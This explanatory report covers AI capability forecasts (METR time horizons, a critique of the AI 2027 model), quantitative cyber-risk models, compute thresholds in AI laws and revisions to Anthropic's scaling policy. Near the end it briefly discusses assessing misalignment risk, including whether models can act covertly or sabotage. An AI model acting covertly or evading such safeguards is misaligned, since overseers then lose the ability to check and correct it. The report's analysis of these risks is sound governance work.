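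The 12-hour estimate had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it was weak grounds for rejecting a forecast. Cotra gave more weight to the individual results. Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least once. AI agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects, such as writing a compiler, that would take a person weeks or months.

Other forecasters expected progress to be faster or slower than it was. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had seen fairly compelling reasons to expect very fast progress in 2025, perhaps an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, reported that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It forecast that growth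 would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) used a large share of developers' compute.

That slowdown had not appeared by November 2026, as far as the available measures show. In May, METR had warned that its tasks could no longer reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) provided an update with much longer tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, which counts against the plateau Ge and colleagues had projected.

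The trend may have changed again because AI now helps to build AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted before publication. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's models had improved at about twice their earlier rate on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing research. A line fitted to all models since 2024 would average over this change, much as the line from 2019 averaged over the arrival of reasoning models.

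Even an accurate trend covers only the kinds of tasks researchers have measured. METR's main tasks have answers that a computer can check, which also makes them easy to train on. The November update added some tasks that require judgement, and models did much worse on these. Newsroom America reports that METR staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

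Horizons for real work also appear to be shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared OpenAI's and Google's figures for their own internal work with horizons that forecasters had converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the conversion, which is another fitted step, and some from the messiness of real work. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted, so they were wrong about the growth rate as well as the level.

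Some abilities have no past scores to extrapolate. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, argues that extrapolating trends often works for tasks that AI can already do to some degree, but fails for those it can't do at all. He points to a 2016 table by the AI researcher Andrew Ng of what AI could and couldn't do, which didn't mention programming, mathematics or image generation. For tasks that AI can't yet do, Erdil would start from the computing power and data that the human brain needs. On his rough assumptions, this gave about a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2030, which he thought was probably too low. The method's inputs are guesses about the brain and about how hard good algorithms are to find.

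## AI forecasts built from many estimated inputs

Erdil's forecast of human-level AI depends on a few guesses. Other forecasters build models with ten or more inputs and set many of them by judgement because there are too few data to fit them. A guessed input can be wrong just as a fitted one can, but forecasters have no sample from which to calculate its likely error.

### The AI 2027 timeline model

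In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) told a detailed story in which AI reaches superintelligence within about three years. They considered 2027 the most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. Forecasters Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic supported the story with a model of when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning an AI that could do the work of 30 times as many programmers as a company has, each as good as the company's best and working 30 times as fast.

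The simpler version of the model extrapolates METR's time horizon at 80% success. A computational physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, set out the main inputs:

- The horizon starts at 15 minutes.
- It first doubles in 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months.
- Growth is exponential with a probability of about 40%, and superexponential (faster than exponential) with about the same probability.
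- In the superexponential case, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.
- A superhuman coder needs a horizon of 1.5 months of work according to Jurkovic, or 10 years according to Lifland.
- AI already speeds up AI research by about 10%, and will speed it up much more by the time a superhuman coder exists.

The simulation repeatedly draws random values for most of these inputs to produce a range of dates. The original version held the 15 minutes and the 10% fixed.

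The 10% has a large effect. If the first doubling takes T months, n doublings take

T + 0.9T + 0.9²T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

This can never exceed 10T, or 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite in under four years. The table shows how many months the horizon takes to reach each forecaster's requirement, leaving out the research speed-up. Starting from 15 minutes, the horizon must double about 10 times to reach Jurkovic's requirement and about 16 times to reach Lifland's.

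| Each doubling is shorter by | Months to a 1.5-month horizon | Months to a 10-year horizon | Months to an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (exponential) | 45 | 73 | never |
| 5% | 36 | 51 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 37 | 45 |
| 15% | 24 | 28 | 30 |

Lifland requires a horizon 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, which adds 28 months to the exponential forecast but only 8 to the superexponential one. Changing the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds would also delay Jurkovic's date by only about 15 months. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation from 15 nanoseconds, the median moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still mid-2026.

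Lifland and Jurkovic had no data for estimating the 10%. They argued that going from one-week tasks to one-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one hour to one week. titotal doubted this because AI models learn from examples and there are far fewer examples of year-long projects.

The research speed-up brings the dates forward again. It also applies to the "exponential" case, so that case grows faster than exponentially too. As a check, titotal ran the speed-up formula backwards and found it implied that AI progress in 2025 was already about 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's estimate of the speed-up was 3% to 30%.

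### Six curves through eleven points

METR's graph had only eleven data points at the time. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three parameters, and the difference in fit was negligible. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other reached a few months. titotal then drew six curves to show how much the forecast depends on the forecaster's story:

| Story | 1.5-month horizon | 10-year horizon |
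|---|---|---|
| Doublings shorten by 20% each | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential curve, with Jurkovic's inputs | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The faster growth of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth accelerates gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR's long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Some of these curves fit worse than others because their stories include a reason to ignore the early data. titotal endorsed none of them, but used them to argue that someone could defend any date from 2026 to never, and that a model with six or more parameters can't narrow that range, since eleven observations are too few to estimate even three.

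Lifland and Jurkovic preferred a more complex version, which starts from the date when AI matches the best human score on RE-Bench. Their write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, with an 80% interval for that date from early 2026 to early 2027. But instead of the curve, the simulation used an interval that each forecaster had entered himself. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and he told titotal that the fitted curve had informed his estimate. Readers who saw the curve could easily have thought that the date came from the data.

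### The revised model and the forecast's record

Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before titotal published it and accepted several of its points. He agreed that a widely shared graph of "AI 2027's prediction" did not represent the model, and he added uncertainty to the 10%. He and his colleagues kept superexponential growth because they argued that AI will eventually outperform people on tasks of every length.

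They published a new model in December 2025. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) moved the superhuman coder from January 2027 to December 2031, using Lifland's median inputs and superexponential growth in both models. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, broke down the five-year change:

- About two years came from a smaller research speed-up before the superhuman coder arrives. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research, and a bug had also made the speed-up too large.
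- About one year came from counting the computing power needed for experiments.
- About one year came from slower projected growth in computing power and staff.
- About one year came from new estimates of other inputs, mostly those for time horizons.

The group reported that improvements to the model had changed its views more than new evidence had. Drawing the old model's inputs at random could not have revealed most of this error, because every run shared the same faulty equations. The new model's forecasts still depend heavily on the shape of the growth curve. With Daniel Kokotajlo's inputs, switching to exponential growth moves the forecast date for the full automation of coding five years later, to 2034.

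The forecasts then shifted back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. That milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding.

In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added a much simpler model with three parameters. Kokotajlo estimated that AI made programmers 2 times as productive, that the gain (the multiplier minus 1) doubled every 5 months, and that an automated coder would correspond to a multiplier of 20. The gain has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

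The simple model gave similar results to the full one, so the extra inputs made little difference to this date. But three guesses can still be badly wrong. Kokotajlo thought the current factor could be as low as about 1.04, which would change the result of the same calculation from 21 months to almost 45.

The full model produced similar dates whether the forecasters based it on programmers' productivity, time horizons or company revenue, which the AI Futures Project found somewhat encouraging. However, this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent estimates would be, because the same people guessed the inputs for all three methods. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple model's results before he chose his productivity inputs.

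The original scenario has been more accurate than criticism of its model might suggest. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. The group's August estimate was 70% to 90%.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* to METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up Anthropic's progress. They calculate that, if METR is right, the speed-up due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expect an AI that can replace a company's best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers or governments deliberately slow progress. Kokotajlo, whose dates were the earliest, had previously given a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

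If they are right, the scenario's date will also have been about right, but that would not show that the original inputs were correct. The model contained known mistakes that made its dates too early, so in that case other errors must have offset them by pushing the dates later.

### From attackers to damage

Forecasting when AI will reach some ability is only part of estimating its risk. A quantitative risk model also converts the ability into expected harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine such models, each for one kind of cyberattack. They all have the same basic form:

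annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

In one of the nine, criminal groups break into small companies through software exposed to the internet, then steal and encrypt the companies' data for ransom. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that 100 groups each make 20 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success causes $500,000 in damage. The annual damage is then $50 million.

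An attack succeeds only if every step does, so the model multiplies the steps' success rates. Five steps that each work 55% of the time give an overall success rate of 5%. If AI raises each step's rate to 60%, the overall rate becomes 7.8%. Suppose AI also increases the number of groups by 20%, the attempts per group by 25% and the damage per successful attack by 20%. Together, these modest changes raise annual damage from $50 million to about $140 million.

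Murray and colleagues first used incident reports, case studies and expert reviews to estimate every input for a world without useful AI. The data are poor because attackers rarely publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks. To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers linked each input to one of two benchmarks. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve them, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities.

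Experts estimated what the value of each input would be if the attackers had an AI and a given task were the hardest it could solve. The ransomware model has ten inputs and five tasks per benchmark, so each expert had to give 50 estimates. The experts then discussed their estimates with each other and revised them. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence in that range. Of the 43 experts invited, nine took part. One estimated that an input would be a third of what it is without AI, and another gave the same answer for all five tasks.

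Murray and colleagues used estimates from human experts only for the ransomware model. For the other eight, they had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different cybersecurity experts. When they compared the two methods on the ransomware model, the AI estimates of success rates were within 6% of the human ones on average, but the AI estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. Multiplying the inputs together could make the human experts' estimate of how much AI increases total damage more than ten times as large as the AI estimate.

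Even the way the researchers convert ranges into averages can change a result. In two of the nine models, the AI of late 2025 appeared to reduce expected damage. One reason was that Claude expected AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way. The other was that it gave narrower and more symmetric ranges than the estimates without AI. For quantities, the average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

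If the most likely damage is $2 million and the range is $1 million to $20 million, the average is $4.8 million. Narrowing the range to $1 million to $3 million cuts the average by more than half, to $2 million, although the most likely damage hasn't changed.

### Multiplying uncertain inputs

Suppose the $50 million estimate is the product of five inputs, each of which could be three times too high or three times too low. Multiplying inputs adds the logarithms of their errors. If those errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the spread of their sum is √5 times the spread of one. The combined uncertainty is then a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If all five inputs are three times too high, or all are three times too low, the factor is 3⁵ = 243. The table also shows intermediate cases, in which every pair of log errors has the same correlation.

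| Correlation between log errors | Combined factor | Range around $50 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | $4 million to $580 million |
| 0.2 | 27 | $1.9 million to $1.4 billion |
| 0.5 | 70 | $0.7 million to $3.5 billion |
| 1 | 243 | $0.2 million to $12 billion |

Correlation also raises the expected damage, because an estimate can be too high by any amount but cannot fall below zero. Suppose the log errors are normally distributed and the factor of three marks a 95% range. If $50 million is the median, the expected damage is about $110 million with independent errors and $2.5 billion with perfectly correlated ones.

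The errors in a cyber-risk model are likely to be correlated. If an AI's success on Cybench puzzles is a poor guide to its ability to attack real companies, experts who rely on the puzzles may overestimate every input they base on them. Murray and colleagues partly account for this correlation by drawing all the inputs for each simulation from the same expert, so an expert who is pessimistic about every input produces consistently high totals. This method captures disagreement between experts but not the mistakes they share.

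The inputs can also affect one another. The companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), acknowledges that more criminals would probably attack if attacks succeeded more often, and that the model leaves this out. The cyber models also leave out improvements in defence, which would reduce damage.

The modellers accept these gaps because filling them would take still more parameters. Five inputs have 10 pairwise correlations, and ten inputs have 45. Experts would also have to guess these correlations, which might change with the AI's ability. Murray and colleagues rejected more detailed models of attacks partly because so many dependencies could lead to overfitting.

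Leaving the correlations out, though, sets them all to zero, which may be far from the truth. Ignoring the correlation did little harm in the example of weighting two forecasts, but here a correlation of just 0.2 more than doubles the combined uncertainty factor. A modeller could instead add just one parameter, a correlation shared by every pair, as in the table, and show the results for several values of it.

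Forecasters can also ask experts for the total damage directly. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* explains that narrow questions are easier to answer, but that experts answering a broad one can draw on what they know about past outcomes, including those reached by routes the model omits. In the five-input example, splitting up the question improves the estimate only if a direct answer would be uncertain by more than a factor of 12, or a factor of 27 if the errors have a correlation of 0.2.

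### Should policymakers use the numbers?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not base policy on estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. A forecaster could justify such an estimate with past cases, a reliable theory or a good track record. There are no past cases of extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate the risk from large asteroids using physics and the frequency of small impacts, but no comparable theory covers technological progress and governance.

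Forecasters of AI risk rely on judgement, and their judgements differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters with strong records. A quarter of the AI experts put it at 12% or more, and a quarter of the forecasters put it close to zero. The participants tried to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

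A forecaster's track record is weak evidence of how well they judge rare events, because ordinary forecasts hardly test that judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but the second never gives a probability below 1%. The second would therefore put a one-in-a-million risk at 1%, yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would get the better score under a common scoring rule. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such forecasts in research or in companies' own decisions, but they argue that governments must be able to justify burdensome restrictions to the people who bear the burden.

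Modellers reply that people who refuse to write down numbers still make assumptions, which nobody else can check. The AI Futures Project concedes that many of its inputs are intuitive guesses, but it values modelling because it lets people weigh considerations openly instead of in their heads. Murray and colleagues hope that published numbers will show experts exactly where they disagree.

The AI 2027 dispute supports both sides. titotal could challenge the 10% figure because the forecasters had published it, and the challenge led to changes. But titotal had to read the code to learn that the simulation did not use the RE-Bench curve. Almost a million people visited the scenario's website within weeks of its release, and most of them probably never looked at the code.

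The objection is also weaker for cybercrime than for extinction, because ransomware attacks happen every year, so researchers can test forecasts against annual damage figures, which they can't do for extinction estimates. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent annual figures show no change, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* would treat that as significant evidence against the model.

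Murray and colleagues hope that regulators will one day use such models to set risk thresholds in terms of expected harm. For now, they advise against basing decisions on their exact figures and suggest using the models to compare options, such as which defences to strengthen first. Comparisons can be more reliable because shared errors cancel. If the estimated damage per attack is three times too high both with and without AI, that error doesn't change the estimated percentage increase in harm. Errors in the estimated effect of AI don't cancel, however, and the human and AI estimates of that effect could differ by more than a factor of ten.

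## Compute and capability thresholds for AI

The main laws on advanced AI apply once a model's training compute passes a set number of operations, without requiring an estimate of expected damage. A developer can calculate the model's training compute before training begins.

### Compute thresholds in three laws

| Law | Training compute | Main duties | Deadline for reporting serious incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
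| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce large-scale risks; protect the model from theft | Without undue delay |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
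| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a safety framework | 72 hours |

The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York can fine up to the same amount for a first violation.

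Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula of six operations per parameter per token gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold and below the American ones. A 50% error in that figure, in either direction, would not move the model across any of the three thresholds.

In the EU, passing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses the risks the law is aimed at. The developer has two weeks to tell the European Commission that a model has passed it, and can argue that the model doesn't pose those risks. The Commission can also add models below the threshold based on, for instance, their abilities or number of users. In the American laws, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so a model below it falls outside the law however capable it is.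 California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting in 2027.

### How compute drifts away from risk

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 3 × 10²⁵ next year and less than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. A model with that ability would then be below all three thresholds.

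Meanwhile, bigger budgets let developers train more models that exceed the threshold. In a 2025 forecast, Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning expected between 103 and 306 models to exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold that moves with the largest training run would keep the number steadier. They expected only about 14 to 16 models a year to come within a factor of ten of the largest run. But a moving threshold would release a model from scrutiny when someone else trained a bigger one, even though the first model would be no safer than before.

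Developers can also shift compute from training a model to running it, by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. By one estimate, using 100 to 1,000 times more of this inference compute can reduce training compute by a factor of about 100. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations could then match one trained with 10²⁶ without reaching any of the thresholds, because none of the three laws counts the compute used to run a finished model.

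Such a model needs a lot of compute for each answer, but that matters less for some dangerous uses than for ordinary ones. Suppose a normal answer takes 10¹⁵ operations and a boosted answer takes 10¹⁸. Cutting training from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations saves enough compute for about 100 million boosted answers. A popular chatbot would use those up quickly, but a criminal group planning a cyberattack might need only a few thousand.

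In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds as a first filter because compute is easy to measure, outsiders can check it, and a threshold exempts the many small developers whose models are nowhere near the frontier. They thought regulators should use compute to pick out models for closer examination, but not to decide which safeguards a model needs. Sara Hooker was more critical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for a fixed number. She preferred a threshold that moves over time, combined with other measures of risk.

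The two positions are closer than they look. If passing the threshold only obliges a developer to run tests and publish documents, a false alarm does little harm, so the threshold can be crude. Missing a dangerous model is the more serious error. The EU can partly correct for it by adding models below the threshold, but the American definitions have no such provision. Compute also has an advantage over any test of a finished model, because the developer can tell before the model exists whether it will pass the threshold.

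### From a threat to a safeguard

A capability threshold is supposed to track danger more closely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) contains one for known biological and chemical weapons, which works roughly like this:

1. **Threat model.** Someone with a basic technical background uses AI to obtain and use a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage.
2. **Written level.** The threshold is an AI system that can "significantly help" such people, for example those with an undergraduate science degree.
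3. **Test.** The developer checks what the model knows and how much it helps people with relevant tasks.
4. **Decision.** Company officials judge whether the model has reached the level, or is too close to rule it out.
5. **Safeguard.** The developer adds classifiers that block dangerous exchanges, restricts who can bypass them, and guards the model against theft.

Anthropic's "significantly help" threshold can't be measured directly, unlike a retailer's nine-month rule for inactive customers, which requires only a calendar. Anthropic has to choose tests that stand in for the threat, decide what score would count as significant help, and hope that a model performs in the tests much as it would for a real attacker. Each of these steps involves a parameter set by judgement, even though the finished rule appears to have only one.

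### Anthropic's first policy

Anthropic published the first version of its policy in September 2023, when language models were mostly chat programs. The company committed to applying a stricter set of safeguards if a model passed a certain level of ability. It called these sets AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 covered the next step up. Anthropic left ASL-4 and beyond mostly undefined until it knew more.

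The early policy was designed to include a measured safety margin. Anthropic would test again whenever effective compute (compute adjusted for better training methods) had grown fourfold. The tests were meant to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Effective compute could grow at most fourfold between tests, so tests that worked as intended would have left a margin of 6/4, or 1.5.

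In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the factor-of-six buffer, and that its methods couldn't confidently predict it anyway. The October 2024 version of its policy replaced the number with informal estimates of how further scaling would affect a model. It also dropped the tests fixed in advance, which could miss new risks or trigger too early, and called instead for a positive case that the model was far enough from the threshold.

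In May 2025, Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had passed the threshold requiring them, although it had not established that the model had done so. The safeguards turned out to be affordable, and Anthropic (2026) counts them among the successes of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company also says the policy led it to build better classifiers.

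The thresholds themselves worked less well. Anthropic found pre-set capability levels "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Some models were clearly close to a threshold, but the company couldn't tell whether they had passed it.

### Passing a test that no longer separates models

Anthropic uses biology as its example of what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the biology tests it can run quickly, so Anthropic can't argue that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either.

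A made-up example shows how a test can be useful for years and then stop being useful. Suppose a model that could really help a novice build a weapon would pass the quick tests 99% of the time, and a knowledgeable model that couldn't would pass 90% of the time. Before testing, the developer thinks its model has a 20% chance of being dangerous.

| Result | Chance that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
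| Before the test | 20% |
| The model fails | 2% |
| The model passes | 22% |

If a model fails a biology test, that is strong evidence that it poses little biological risk, so the results were clear while models kept failing. A pass hardly changes the estimate of risk. More tests of the same kind wouldn't help much, because a model that knows a lot of biology tends to pass them all because of that knowledge.

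A better test would measure whether people with the model do better at real laboratory work than people without it. Anthropic supported a large trial of this kind, but the results were ambiguous. The trial also took so long that Anthropic had more powerful models by the time it ended. Forecasters who use long estimation windows have a similar problem.

When a company is unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold, it is sensible to choose safeguards as if the model had, because the company only needs to judge that the possible harm outweighs the burden of acting. But Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would also persuade governments and other companies to act, and "we can't rule it out" turned out to be a weak argument for that.

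### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Taken at face value, that meant the company would stop if it couldn't make a model safe enough.

Version 3.0, from February 2026, removed the commitment. Anthropic split its safeguards into those it plans to adopt regardless of what others do and those it recommends for the whole industry. Its ASL-3 protections stayed in the first group. Security strong enough to stop theft by most state-backed hackers moved to the second, which Anthropic wrote it could not promise to follow alone. Anthropic also stopped listing safeguards for future levels. It now says developers should make a "strong argument" that their models won't cause a catastrophe, but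 leaves open how they would show this.

Anthropic's main reason was that if it paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. It also doubted that it could meet the highest standards by itself, and cited a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was not currently possible.

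In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund assess the change for GovAI, an AI governance research organisation. They disliked it at first, mainly because dropping the commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they later viewed it more positively. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and an "escape clause" in the earlier policy already let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level without them. On balance, they preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new transparency measures.

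They also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Declaring that a model had crossed a high threshold would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it. This is related to Goodhart's law, but it doesn't require anyone to cheat on a test. When the evidence supports either answer, the consequences of one answer can determine the decision without the people deciding noticing.

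Requiring less of a company when its model crosses a threshold reduces the company's incentive to deny that the model is dangerous, but also weakens the threshold as a safeguard.

### The threshold for automated research

The threshold that gave Anthropic the most trouble concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring every other danger closer. The company has reworded it repeatedly:

| Version | Date | What would cross the threshold |
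|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | AI that can significantly advance AI development |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Two levels: AI that fully automates the work of entry-level researchers, and AI that dramatically speeds up scaling |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | AI that compresses two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | The same, with progress measured by what AI can do and not by how productive researchers are |
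| 3.4 | July 2026 | Progress must be twice as fast as before and seem likely to accelerate further |

On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the entry-level threshold, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy removed that threshold and kept only a version of the higher one. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic also dropped its promise that, once a model reached the lower threshold, it would write a case showing how it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. The timing doesn't prove a motive, since the company rewrote the whole policy at once and was already publishing sabotage risk reports that it wasn't strictly required to publish. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is fixing a badly drafted threshold or removing an inconvenient one.

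In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects every leading developer to change a threshold, or find a way to ignore it, when a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. He also expects developers to act on an obviously dangerous model even if it is technically below the threshold. He would accept looser rules if there were good evidence for them, but he wants companies to follow the existing rule when a release is pending, even if that is burdensome and seems silly.

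Version 3.4 treats the threshold as crossed if a model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times their cost, or if the pace of progress doubles and automation plausibly caused much of the increase. In the policy's example of doubling, compute grows threefold in a normal year and training methods become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. At twice that pace, two years of progress happen in one, and effective compute grows 81-fold.

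The July revision made clear that AI doesn't cross the threshold just by keeping progress from slowing. Suppose progress on some index of ability has been running at 10 points a year and would now have slowed to 5 without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 10. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but Anthropic doesn't count the threshold as crossed because progress is no faster than before. The company concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

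Whichever wording applies, someone has to fit a trend to find out whether the pace has doubled. In the public version of its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up was less than a factor of 2. METR read the private version and calculated that one of its leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97 (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a factor above 2 plausible.

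METR's later estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, so the chance of a true doubling was not far from even. Alternative assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well. Although the doubling threshold is a single number, applying it requires an estimate from a fitted model, with the usual uncertainty.

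### Crossing a threshold by forecast

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the filing with the documents around it. Anthropic based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the company was uncertain.

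The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to "observe or expect" a doubling. Zinner explains that expectation has to count because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress shows up in benchmark scores. Anthropic had acknowledged in an earlier filing that it had identified a past acceleration only after it happened.

Acting on a forecast avoids that delay, but outsiders can check a forecast even less easily than a test result. Anthropic had made METR withhold its forecasts for future models, arguing that the redacted information could help competitors speed up. The filing also didn't specify which future models it referred to or how much acceleration was expected from them.

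Under version 3.4, crossing this threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, central records of all critical development work, systematic tests of its models' alignment, and better internal attacks on its own safeguards. Anthropic doesn't commit to stopping development, and it promises to delay only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors or when all of them have shown strong safety measures. It remains free to pause at any time.

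Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models at the end of November so that its safety measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the pause in an essay. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, presents the company's voluntary actions as first steps towards a law that would include risk assessments, outside evaluators and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

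These events are some evidence for Williams and Freund's point about incentives, since Anthropic declared that a threshold had been crossed, on uncertain evidence, after it had made such a declaration less burdensome. But a company preparing to sell shares also has a legal reason to disclose risks, so the new policy may explain little of the decision. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 as the current policy on December 2.

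### Risk Reports and their reviewers

Version 3.0 relies much less on thresholds and more on Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. Each report covers the company's public models and its riskiest internal ones. It must describe the threats, the models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decide whether the assessment is good enough. If they justify the risk largely by arguing that competitors pose similar risks anyway, the board and an independent trust must also approve.

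On METR's trend since 2024, time horizons roughly quadruple in six months. Anthropic therefore has to publish a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already analysed.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment through eight linked claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. As Mowshowitz explains, it treats each part of the risk as the product of three things: how likely the misalignment is, how much harm it would do, and what share of that harm the safeguards would fail to prevent. This is the structure of a quantitative risk model, but the report concludes that the risk is "low" instead of giving a number. Mowshowitz accepts the formula as an accounting identity but doubts that anyone can measure its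 parts.

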